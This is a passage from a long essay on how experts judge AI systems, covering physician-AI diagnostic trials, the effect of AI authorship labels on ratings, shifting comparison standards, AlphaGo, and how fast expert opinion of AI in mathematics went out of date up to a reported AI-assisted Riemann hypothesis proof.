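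Radiologists also took longer with the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct the two errors, a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to both. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, later argued for this division of work in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. He said in a 2025 statement from the Radiological Society of North America that radiology was "stuck between distrust and dependence".

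### Physicians with language models

Language models give physicians an explanation as well as a probability, which might make good advice easier to recognise, but the first well-known trial was discouraging. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six difficult cases, drawn from the 105 that Berner and colleagues had used to test QMR and competing programs. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other physicians and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

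The trial did not show that doctors ignore good advice, though many people took its result as proof that they do. The physicians wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the one they used for GPT-4 alone, so part of the gap may come from the difference in prompts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which included poor prompts, attachment to a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions.

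GPT-4 is now several generations old, and most later trials have found that AI helps. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 physicians on the same cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with the physician's and commented on both. The physicians pasted in the whole case, which removed most of the prompting problem. They scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI. The paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in one place and 87% in another, and neither assisted group did clearly worse than the AI alone.

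The gap was much wider in kidney medicine. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, complex cases with no answer options and let them name up to three diagnoses. After giving their own answers, those with AI help saw a GPT-5 suggestion that had been fixed in advance, so differences in prompting can't explain how they used it.

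| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

The first two trials scored the quality of the reasoning and the last two counted correct answers, so only comparisons within a row are very informative. Doctors did much better with AI in the last three trials, but their average was still below the AI's in every row.

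Bentegeac and colleagues also tracked individual answers. In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctor corrected the answer in 85 of these cases (48%) and did not adopt the right diagnosis in the other 93. By contrast, of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues accepted correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong. They did so in 77% of cases when they thought at least one cited source supported the AI's answer, and in 34% when they thought none did. Giving weight to the sources was reasonable, since the AI was right more often when its sources supported it. But some physicians also dropped a correct answer because they found the sources convincing, which is a form of over-reliance.

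The benefit of AI varied across other trials. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested decisions about treatment and next steps. GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points, but they spent about two minutes longer on each case. The largest gain came from Pakistan, where physicians first took a course on using AI. Bentegeac and colleagues report that those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The training may have contributed to this gain, and so may the low score without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a correct diagnosis in 65% of visits without AI and 75% with it, in simulated consultations where doctors had to talk to a patient instead of reading a summary.

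There is some evidence from real clinics too. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that alerts clinicians only when it detects a possible mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan and then read a language model's comments. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found that the health workers changed what they prescribed for more than half of their patients. These changes were not necessarily improvements, but they show that the health workers did not dismiss the model's comments.

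### Overruling the machine

In the trials above, the physician always made the final decision. In the dermatology study, when exactly one of the physician and the AI was right at first, physicians declined the AI's correct answer 61 times and kept their own correct answer against the AI's 31 times. They were therefore right in 31 of 92 refusals, or 34%. If they had refused the AI's answer every time exactly one of the two was right, they would have been right in only 22% of those cases, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the expert is right more than half the time. Overall, the physicians gave 608 correct answers after seeing the AI's answers, and would have given 644 by copying them.

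These were exam-style questions with no patient present. In ordinary work, a professional may know things that no test captures, so her decisions to overrule the machine could be better than they look in an experiment. Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined this in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of 15 companies that employed low-skilled service workers and had introduced a job test. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could make an exception and hire a yellow applicant over an available green one. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If the exceptions had rested mainly on good private information, those managers should have done better than the others. This result is about how long workers stayed, though, and some managers may have been looking for something else.

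Professionals can also disregard a decision aid by not consulting it. Sieck and Arkes describe a formula that helped an emergency department decide which patients had a dangerous heart condition. It performed very well while the researchers required doctors to use it, but once it became optional, doctors in the same department used it for only 2.8% of patients. In a survey of US emergency physicians, 96% had heard of a simple and effective rule for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time.

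These figures don't show what the doctors thought of the aids. As with the early medical programs, a doctor can't know from a good average score whether the aid is right about the patient in front of her. She may also worry about her reputation. Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictional physician's skill from 1 to 7 (*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*). The average rating was 5.93 when the physician used no AI and 3.79 when the physician relied on it as the main decision-making tool. A doctor who expects that reaction has a reason to keep her own answer even if she believes the machine is better.

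### When the expert is right to discount

An expert should give a machine's answer less weight when she has relevant information that the machine lacks. In the radiology experiment, clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI never had access to it for privacy reasons. If the AI reports an 80% chance of pneumonia because of a pale patch on the lung, and the patient's records show that the patch has been there for ten years, the radiologist should largely ignore the 80%. Anyone would ignore a formula's prediction about the professor with the broken leg for the same reason.

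But this is a reason to discount the answer only for that patient. The 100 scans at the start of this section show the value of being selective. The radiologist is right on 75 if she always keeps her own answer and on 82 if she always adopts the system's. If she could use the patients' records to identify the six scans where only she was right, and accept the system's answer on all the others, she would be right on 88. Researchers can't tell a selective expert from one who discounts everything by a low average weight of advice alone, so they need to check whether the expert discounts more in the cases where she has extra information.

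Most trials with language models give experts little chance to use information the model lacks. Goh and colleagues warn that clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in the trial's cases, so it did not test interviewing a patient or knowing the setting. The physician read the same summary as the model and lost an advantage she would have at the bedside. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 clinical studies in which language models beat humans in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of the models in those studies are out of date, but a physician who defers to a model less on the ward than she would in an experiment may be reasoning well.

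With a chatbot, the physician can often remove this reason for discounting by typing in what she knows. But if she also enters her diagnosis, the system may repeat it in what looks like an independent second opinion. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, yet the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. When a physician enters only the facts, agreement is better evidence for her diagnosis, and disagreement is less likely to come from something the system did not know.

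## How labels and standards of comparison affect ratings

A physician who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may rate the answer lower because she knows it came from a machine, regardless of its content. Her rating also depends on whether she compares the answer with what a leading specialist would write or what an ordinary colleague would. Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing the author by having people rate identical work under different labels.

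### Medical advice

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) used 65 questions that patients had posted on an online forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. The 1,454 participants, all living in the US, each read one question and one reply. The researchers told them that the reply came from a physician or a chatbot, regardless of who had written it. Participants rated the reply from 1 to 5.

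| Rating | Real author | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | ChatGPT | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Quality | Physician | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Trust | ChatGPT | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Trust | Physician | 3.12 | 2.76 |

The chatbot label lowered quality ratings by 0.12 to 0.25 points and trust ratings by 0.36. A reply's actual author affected ratings much more. Even when people knew that ChatGPT had written a reply, they rated it well above the physicians' replies. About twice as many people ended up in the groups told "physician" as in those told "chatbot". If this happened because the researchers excluded people who misremembered the label, the groups may not be fully comparable.

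Part of the gap may arise because people rate advice higher when it is attributed to a physician, rather than lower when it is attributed to an AI. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), the same AI-written advice scored about half a standard deviation higher for overall quality with an "Expert" label than with no label. But a preference for human expertise can't easily explain the results of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. Its participants rated medical advice about 0.28 standard deviations less reliable whether the label named an AI or a human working with an AI as the author.

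Few of these experiments used professionals. JikGuard's news report *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* describes one in which doctors evaluated medical answers with and without labels showing which came from AI. The doctors rated the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy when they were labeled.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) found no penalty for answers known to come from AI. Five hospital physicians put their own clinical questions to three language models and rated the answers. Later they rated answers to new questions without knowing which came from a model and which from a human researcher. The models' median score was 4 out of 5 both times. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the questions were different and the physicians had operated the models themselves the first time. They may have liked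 being able to ask follow-up questions, which could have raised their first scores and hidden a penalty.

Specialists do not seem to rate AI advice lower than expert advice when they can't tell which is which. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated replies to letters from a newspaper advice column without knowing whether an AI or an expert had written each reply. The AI's replies averaged 3.46 out of 5 for scientific quality and the experts' averaged 3.21, a difference that could be due to chance.

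Professionals may also think less of a colleague for using AI but no less of the AI itself. Clinicians surveyed by Yang and colleagues rated a physician who relied on AI as much less skilled than one who did not use it, but they rated AI about equally useful whichever physician they had read about.

### Writing and code

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of label experiments, which tested creative writing. Across 16 experiments, 27,491 participants gave a text lower ratings when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. The ratings were 6.2% lower on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

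In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 readers one of two very short stories, both written by an AI. Readers rated the stories 4.72 out of 7 on average when the label named a human author and 4.52 when it named an AI. The study was too small to distinguish this 4% gap from chance, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the larger study. The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. Their typical estimate of the writing time was 148 minutes when the label named a human and six minutes when it named an AI.

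A label can also change which of two texts people prefer. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one anecdote in different styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They asked 556 people which version fitted the style better.

| What people saw | People who chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| No authors | 55.3% |
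| The true authors | 47.8% |
| The authors swapped | 61.5% |

Raters slightly preferred GPT-4's writing only when they didn't know who had written each text. Swapping the authorship labels changed people's choices by 14 percentage points and those of language models acting as judges by 34, so replacing human raters with an AI would not remove the bias.

In other studies, readers did not penalise writing for being labelled as AI-written. Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026), in *Man vs. machine*, tested 366 people in 11 countries who follow policy research, most of them with at least a master's degree. These readers rated AI-written blog posts slightly lower than human ones, but telling them that an AI had written the post almost cancelled the difference. Both effects were only marginally significant. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found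 that political messages changed people's views by about the same amount whether they were labelled as written by an AI or by a human.

The best evidence from professionals in a technical field comes from software. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the author was described as junior or senior and as having used AI or not. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, while a senior job title raised them by 0.18 standard deviations.

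Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, and familiarity may be why they didn't penalise it. Butler and colleagues compare their result with an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. However, some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the label. The label also described a person using AI as a tool, and the engineers might have been harder on code written by an AI alone.

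People still in training may react more like the public. In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) had 60 master's students in translation rate and revise two translations, and half the students saw false labels. Students trusted a text less, rated it more cautiously and revised it more heavily when it was labelled as AI-generated, even when the translations were equally good. The study was small and can't show whether experienced translators would do the same.

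A lower rating under an AI label can be reasonable when the rater can't check the content. A patient who knows that chatbots sometimes invent references has a reason to trust medical advice less if it is labeled as AI-generated. A specialist who can check the references has less need of the label. The label also gives a reader no further information about the style of a passage she has just read.

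These penalties are also too small to explain large errors. A 6% penalty lowers a fair rating of 80 to about 75, so an expert who gives the system 50 must have another reason. Her rating can change much more depending on what she compares the system with.

### One system and three standards

Suppose an AI system, a leading specialist and a typical practitioner each choose a treatment for the same 100 patients, of whom 80 are routine cases and 20 are hard ones. The patients also choose for themselves, without help. The numbers of correct choices are invented.

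| | Routine (80) | Hard (20) | All (100) | System's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 72 | 4 | 76 | |
| Best specialist | 78 | 16 | 94 | −18 |
| Typical practitioner | 70 | 5 | 75 | +1 |
| No help | 38 | 2 | 40 | +36 |

The system performs much worse than the best specialist, matches the typical practitioner, and is far better than no help. Three experts could agree on every number in this table and still rate the system poor, average and excellent, because each compared it to a different standard.

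A specialist has two reasons to think first of the 18-point gap. First, other doctors send her their hardest cases. If half of her own patients are hard cases, the system would be right on 55% of them and the best specialist on 89%, a gap of 34 points. Second, she works with and learns from the best people in her field and seldom watches an ordinary practitioner handle an ordinary case. Both explanations are plausible, but the label experiments did not test them. The first also holds only if the system has trouble with the same cases as people, and language models often don't.

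In Science-Based Medicine, the neurologist Steven Novella explicitly holds language models to a high standard. He divides doctors into three levels. A competent doctor, such as one finishing an internship, knows what to do in perhaps 95% of cases. An expert can also handle most of the rest, and a master can handle the hardest one in a thousand. He puts language models "barely at the competency level", which he considers too low to practise medicine. Readers who have typical cases in mind may take this verdict as harsher than it is, because by his rough figures a doctor at that level can manage the great majority of patients. He has other reasons for caution, including that written cases are much tidier than real patients.

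Novella was discussing a study in which language models failed to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* explains that medical students scored the models against a reference manual. Such a score can't show whether the models did worse than doctors would have, because doctors might fail many of the same cases.

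Even when people agree to compare an AI with humans, they can disagree about which humans to choose. In a 2026 study in *Science*, physicians compared an AI's lists of possible diagnoses with those of attending physicians in 76 emergency cases, without knowing which lists came from the AI. They rated the AI's lists as equal or better at every stage, according to epocrates, a medical information service. Headlines announced that AI had beaten emergency doctors. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, in the newsletter youcanknowthings, objects that the human results came from only two physicians, neither of them an emergency doctor, and that the task wasn't really what emergency doctors do. If so, the study is good evidence about how the AI compares with those two physicians, but weaker evidence about how it compares with emergency doctors.

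Professionals can sensibly judge an AI against different standards when asked to. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, participants tried an AI that helps examine patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Of the participants, 87.5% recommended it for inexperienced examiners, but only 56.3% recommended it for experts in the condition. Asking only whether the AI was good would have mixed these two opinions together.

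### Changing the standard after a machine meets it

People sometimes raise the standard once a machine has reached it. In her 2004 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck described how people stop regarding solving a problem as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it. A popular version of the idea defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it relied on brute-force calculation and did not understand the game.

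The critics can reasonably argue that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. People had expected a machine that played chess brilliantly to be able to reason about other things too, but Deep Blue played brilliantly by searching through a huge number of positions, and it could do nothing else. That doesn't change how well it played chess. An expert who says "that isn't real intelligence" may be right, but she underrates the machine if she also lowers her estimate of what it can do.

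Something similar has happened with medical exams. Novella accepts that language models soon outscored doctors on multiple-choice exams, and says this led researchers to try longer cases closer to clinical work. The change is easy to defend, since patients do not arrive with a list of possible answers. It would be harder to defend if the critics refused to say what score on the new test would impress them, because then no result could show they were wrong.

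### AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go had a chance to judge a machine shortly before a public test. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won all five games against Fan Hui, the European champion. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016.

Professionals who studied AlphaGo's games against Fan found mistakes, particularly in how the program judged the board as a whole. Fan held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks. AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol of South Korea, held the highest and had won 18 international titles. Many professionals concluded that the program was not yet at Lee's level, and Lee predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

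Professionals misjudged AlphaGo partly because they compared its moves with those of a strong human player. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50. It therefore sometimes played moves that looked slack to professionals because they gave up points for no obvious reason.

Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and has two moves to choose from. The first wins by 20 points 85% of the time and loses otherwise. The second wins by only a point and a half, but does so 97% of the time. AlphaGo would choose the second, and a professional might think it gave up more than 18 points. People can't calculate their chances so precisely, so they try to build a large lead as protection against later mistakes. This habit is sensible for people, but it made some of AlphaGo's sound moves look like errors.

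Some of AlphaGo's strange moves were mistakes, and professionals who thought so were right. In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant move that AlphaGo had not anticipated, and the program then made several mistakes and lost.

AlphaGo had also become much stronger between the two matches. DeepMind later rated the October version at 3,144 and the March version at 3,739 on the Elo scale, a gap that means the March version should beat the October version in about 97% of games. The professionals may therefore have judged the October games fairly well and still been badly wrong about the March match. They had no newer games to study, and only DeepMind knew how much the program had improved.

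## How expert opinion goes out of date as systems improve

Specialists in many fields now have the same problem with language models that Go professionals had with AlphaGo. A mathematician who tested a model carefully last year may have judged it accurately, but her opinion could be badly wrong about the model her colleagues use today.

### How quickly an opinion ages

A system's task time horizon is one way to measure the problem. It is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a given success rate. If a system succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% time horizon would be shorter.

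If the time horizon doubles every *d* months and an expert last checked it *t* months ago, her estimate is too low by a factor of 2^(t/d).

| Time since she last looked | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Horizon doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 24 months | 10.8 | 64 |

How much this matters depends on how long the work takes. Suppose the time horizon was one hour when she tested the system and is eight hours a year later. In both years, the system can usually do a ten-minute task and would probably fail at a six-month project. Her old opinion is wrong mainly about tasks that take between one and eight hours. A specialist whose work consists of half-day tasks may therefore need to change her mind completely, while a colleague with longer projects notices little difference.

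Results on the Remote Labor Index show how quickly an opinion of AI can go out of date. The benchmark measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so anyone still relying on the first figure underestimated the best agent by almost 39 points. Even an expert who had tried recent models could have underestimated the best one by about 20 points if they had used only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21% in Anthropic's results.

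Even the best agent still fell short of the professional on most of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A manager who said in 2025 that AI could not replace her staff may have been right then and may still be right now, but her view would be out of date if she thought that little had changed.

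### Why experts fall behind

The simplest reason an expert's opinion goes out of date is that they last tried an older model. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, so many mathematicians probably had little recent experience of AI in the spring. The figures are only a rough guide, because they exclude any unacknowledged use and don't show which models people used.

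Expert opinion can also be out of date when it is based on a new model, because a new model can be weaker than older ones. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and had 30 experts grade the anonymised solutions. One system used Kimi K3, a model released that summer that anyone can download. All of its solutions contained major errors, and the reviewers thought it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems. A mathematician who had tried only Kimi K3 would have had an opinion of AI that was at least ten months out of date.

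Experts can't always avoid this lag. AI companies often have stronger models they have not released, so outsiders may be unable to test the best system until months after it exists.

Other experts use a good model but put little effort into getting the best results from it. First Proof also tested ProofCouncil, a harness (software that organises many calls to a model) built on GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, while the model alone solved seven for $36. Most people who try a model on their own problem will get results closer to those of the model alone.

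The mathematician Ernest Ryu got much more out of ChatGPT by persisting, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In October 2025, he asked it about an optimisation method that Yurii Nesterov had proposed in 1983. Nobody had been able to prove that the method always settles on the best value. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu incorrect proofs, but some of the steps before each error were correct and useful. He checked every answer and put the good parts into the next prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof for a simplified version of the problem, and he solved the full problem a few days later.

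If Ryu had stopped at the first wrong proof, he could have truthfully reported that ChatGPT had failed. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, told Quanta Magazine that many researchers do stop, because everything the model tells them is slightly wrong. Their opinions can then stay out of date for a long time, since people who have given up on one model are unlikely to test the next.

The LessWrong essay gives a more speculative explanation, that people focus on the remaining flaws as models improve. Its author, a software engineer, used to find a model's mistakes funny, when expectations were low, and now finds them frustrating. On this view, focusing on small flaws leads people to give too little credit for past progress and then to expect too little in future. The engineer mentions highly skilled users of AI who doubt that it will replace human engineers within ten years, but they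 may be right, so their doubts are not evidence of bias.

Heavier use could also make an improved model seem no better, even to an unbiased expert. A programmer who gives a model ten tasks a week sees three failures if it gets 30% of them wrong. If the next model gets only 5% wrong but she gives it 200 tasks a week, she sees ten. She may also give each new model harder work. If she always chose tasks at the current model's 50% time horizon, the task length (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time, she would see half of them fail however much the models improved.

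Researchers could test the argument by having the same experts rate successive models on a fixed set of tasks. If the argument is right, the ratings should fall further below the measured scores as the models improve.

### How long FrontierMath lasted

Mathematics is a good field for following expert opinion over time, because mathematicians can usually agree on whether an answer is correct and several famous ones have said publicly what they expected. In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a test of several hundred unpublished problems, written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each has a definite answer that is very hard to guess but that a computer can check. Six leading models had plenty of time and could write and run code, but none solved more than 2% of the problems.

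Fields Medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers looked at some of the research-level problems. Gowers had no idea how to solve them. Tao thought that in the near term, only an expert in the area, or someone like a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software, could solve them. He predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years" (Wolf, 2025).

The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) quotes Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, calling this "far better than our team expected so soon after release". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard was shocked, according to a SegmentFault summary of his blog post.

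This score did not prove Tao wrong. Pillay explains that about a quarter of the problems were at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and only the hardest quarter came from the frontier of research. Tao had been commenting on research-level problems, and o3 could have reached 25% without solving any of those. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that some problems needed fewer ideas than their writers thought, and that people who couldn't see the problems couldn't know what a higher score meant. Anyone who concluded in December 2024 that AI could do a quarter of research mathematics was overrating it.

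By April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the original questions, and Epoch began work on a fourth tier of problems that would challenge even academic mathematicians, according to Scientific American. Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of these problems "for decades".

| Date | System | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Original set | under 2% |
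| December 2024 | o3 | Original set | 25.2% |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Tier 4 | 6.3% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4, revised | 98% |

The last two scores come from *AI co-mathematician* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the rise comes from how the systems were run. Google's AI co-mathematician had no limit on how often it could call its models, while Epoch's standard test stops a model after a million tokens (short pieces of text).

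Some of the rise also came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. When the official answer was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly was marked wrong, so the earlier scores were probably too low. Before the revision, an expert could therefore have underrated the models even after reading the latest published result.

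Even so, progress was faster than Tao predicted. Twenty-two months after FrontierMath appeared, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on problems that Epoch had designed to be harder than the ones Tao saw.

Mathematicians' expectations about research as a whole varied more. Around the time of the launch, Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, told Epoch AI that AI would overtake humans at research in "about ten years or so". He discounted claims that AI could never really understand mathematics, because he had heard strong chess players say the same about computers and chess. Tao did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three or four years, but he thought full automation might be possible within a decade if someone invested enough.

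Others expected much faster progress. According to Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill*, a journalist told Tao in June 2024 that xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy thought mathematics would be "solved" in two to three years. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher trained in mathematics, predicted that superhuman mathematical AI would plausibly arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s. About a year later, he wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace.

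### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known forecasts about AI and mathematics concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It is about the zeta function, whose inputs and outputs are complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). Riemann believed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only when the real part of the input is 1/2. If he was right, mathematicians can estimate very precisely how many primes there are below any given number.

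In July 2025, after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. His reasons, quoted in Willison (2025), included the models' trouble with long projects and planning. Litt added that AI developers might solve some or all of these problems soon, so he was judging the evidence at the time, not ruling out a surprise.

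In April 2026, Tao compared AI models to jumping robots that could sometimes get over a six-foot wall but were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math", Quanta Magazine reported. Igor Pak, his colleague at the University of California, Los Angeles, expected some of the hardest problems to remain unsolved for centuries. He doubted, for example, that AI would make any progress on whether sums like π + e can be written as fractions. Ryu, who had been at the same university before he joined OpenAI, expected "really impressive, substantial discoveries" with the help of AI within about a year.

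The discoveries came sooner than that. Williams (2026) gives the dates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In May, an OpenAI model settled a fairly famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

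In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on a question close to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros in question have a real part of 1/2, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. James Maynard of the University of Oxford praised the result for containing a real new idea. But he sees "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself, according to Howlett's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*.

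Maynard's objection was sound, because even a result of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis. Of the first million whole numbers, 99.9% are not perfect squares, and that percentage approaches 100 as the range grows, yet there are infinitely many squares. Similarly, "100% of zeros" could leave exceptions, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false.

On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong, so it was sensible to doubt the first announcement. On November 21, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had confirmed every step.

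*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which supports Maynard's view of the August work. Alpöge describes the proof as descended from an argument Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem. His timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to November 16, so a mathematician who last read the news in September would have missed the whole development. Maynard had been right about one approach, but anyone who took his remark to mean that AI would not prove the hypothesis for years was wrong within about three months.

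The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had kept up with AI's progress. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner the evening before he heard of the proof. Someone suggested that AI was still several years away from proving the hypothesis, and he answered that one could no longer be sure of such things. By then, AI had already proved a limit on how far the zeros could be from Riemann's line.

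### Misjudging the systems or the pace

According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. An expert could make such an error by underrating today's models, or by judging them correctly but underestimating how quickly later ones will improve. The second mistake matters much more when the goal is distant.

If a system's time horizon is *h* and a goal requires a horizon of *H*, the system will reach the goal in

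d × log₂(H/h) months.

Suppose the goal requires a time horizon 512 times today's (nine doublings), and the horizon really doubles every four months.

| What the expert believes | Doublings needed | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 9 | 36 months |
| The system's horizon is half its true length | 10 | 40 months |
| The horizon doubles every 7 months | 9 | 63 months |

Underrating the system by half delays her forecast by only four months, while underestimating the pace of improvement delays it by more than two years. Solving famous problems also takes ideas that may not depend on the length of a task, so nobody could have used this formula to predict when the Riemann proof would come. But the formula explains how someone who knows the current models very well can still be wrong by years.

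Tao seems to fit this description. In 2025, he and three colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. In April 2026, he described AI models as good at finding easy problems in long lists, with scattered successes among many unreported failures. That was a reasonable summary of the systems he could use, and he is very unlikely to have based it on an old model or a brief trial.

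Litt also knew the models well. He told Epoch AI in January 2026 that they could not do any task that takes a human six months. By April he saw no sign of progress slowing, and said he would be shocked if AI did not surpass every human mathematician in many ways within 20 years. Twenty years was his upper limit, so an earlier arrival would not make him wrong. The researchers Schmitt described, who stopped talking to models because of their errors, are much more likely than Litt to have underrated the systems of the time.

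Mathematicians may also have overestimated how hard the problem was. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. His draft is more than 900 pages long, and he says it is unfinished and has many problems. If it works, the hypothesis was closer to a human proof than most experts believed, and part of their surprise came from misjudging the problem rather than AI.

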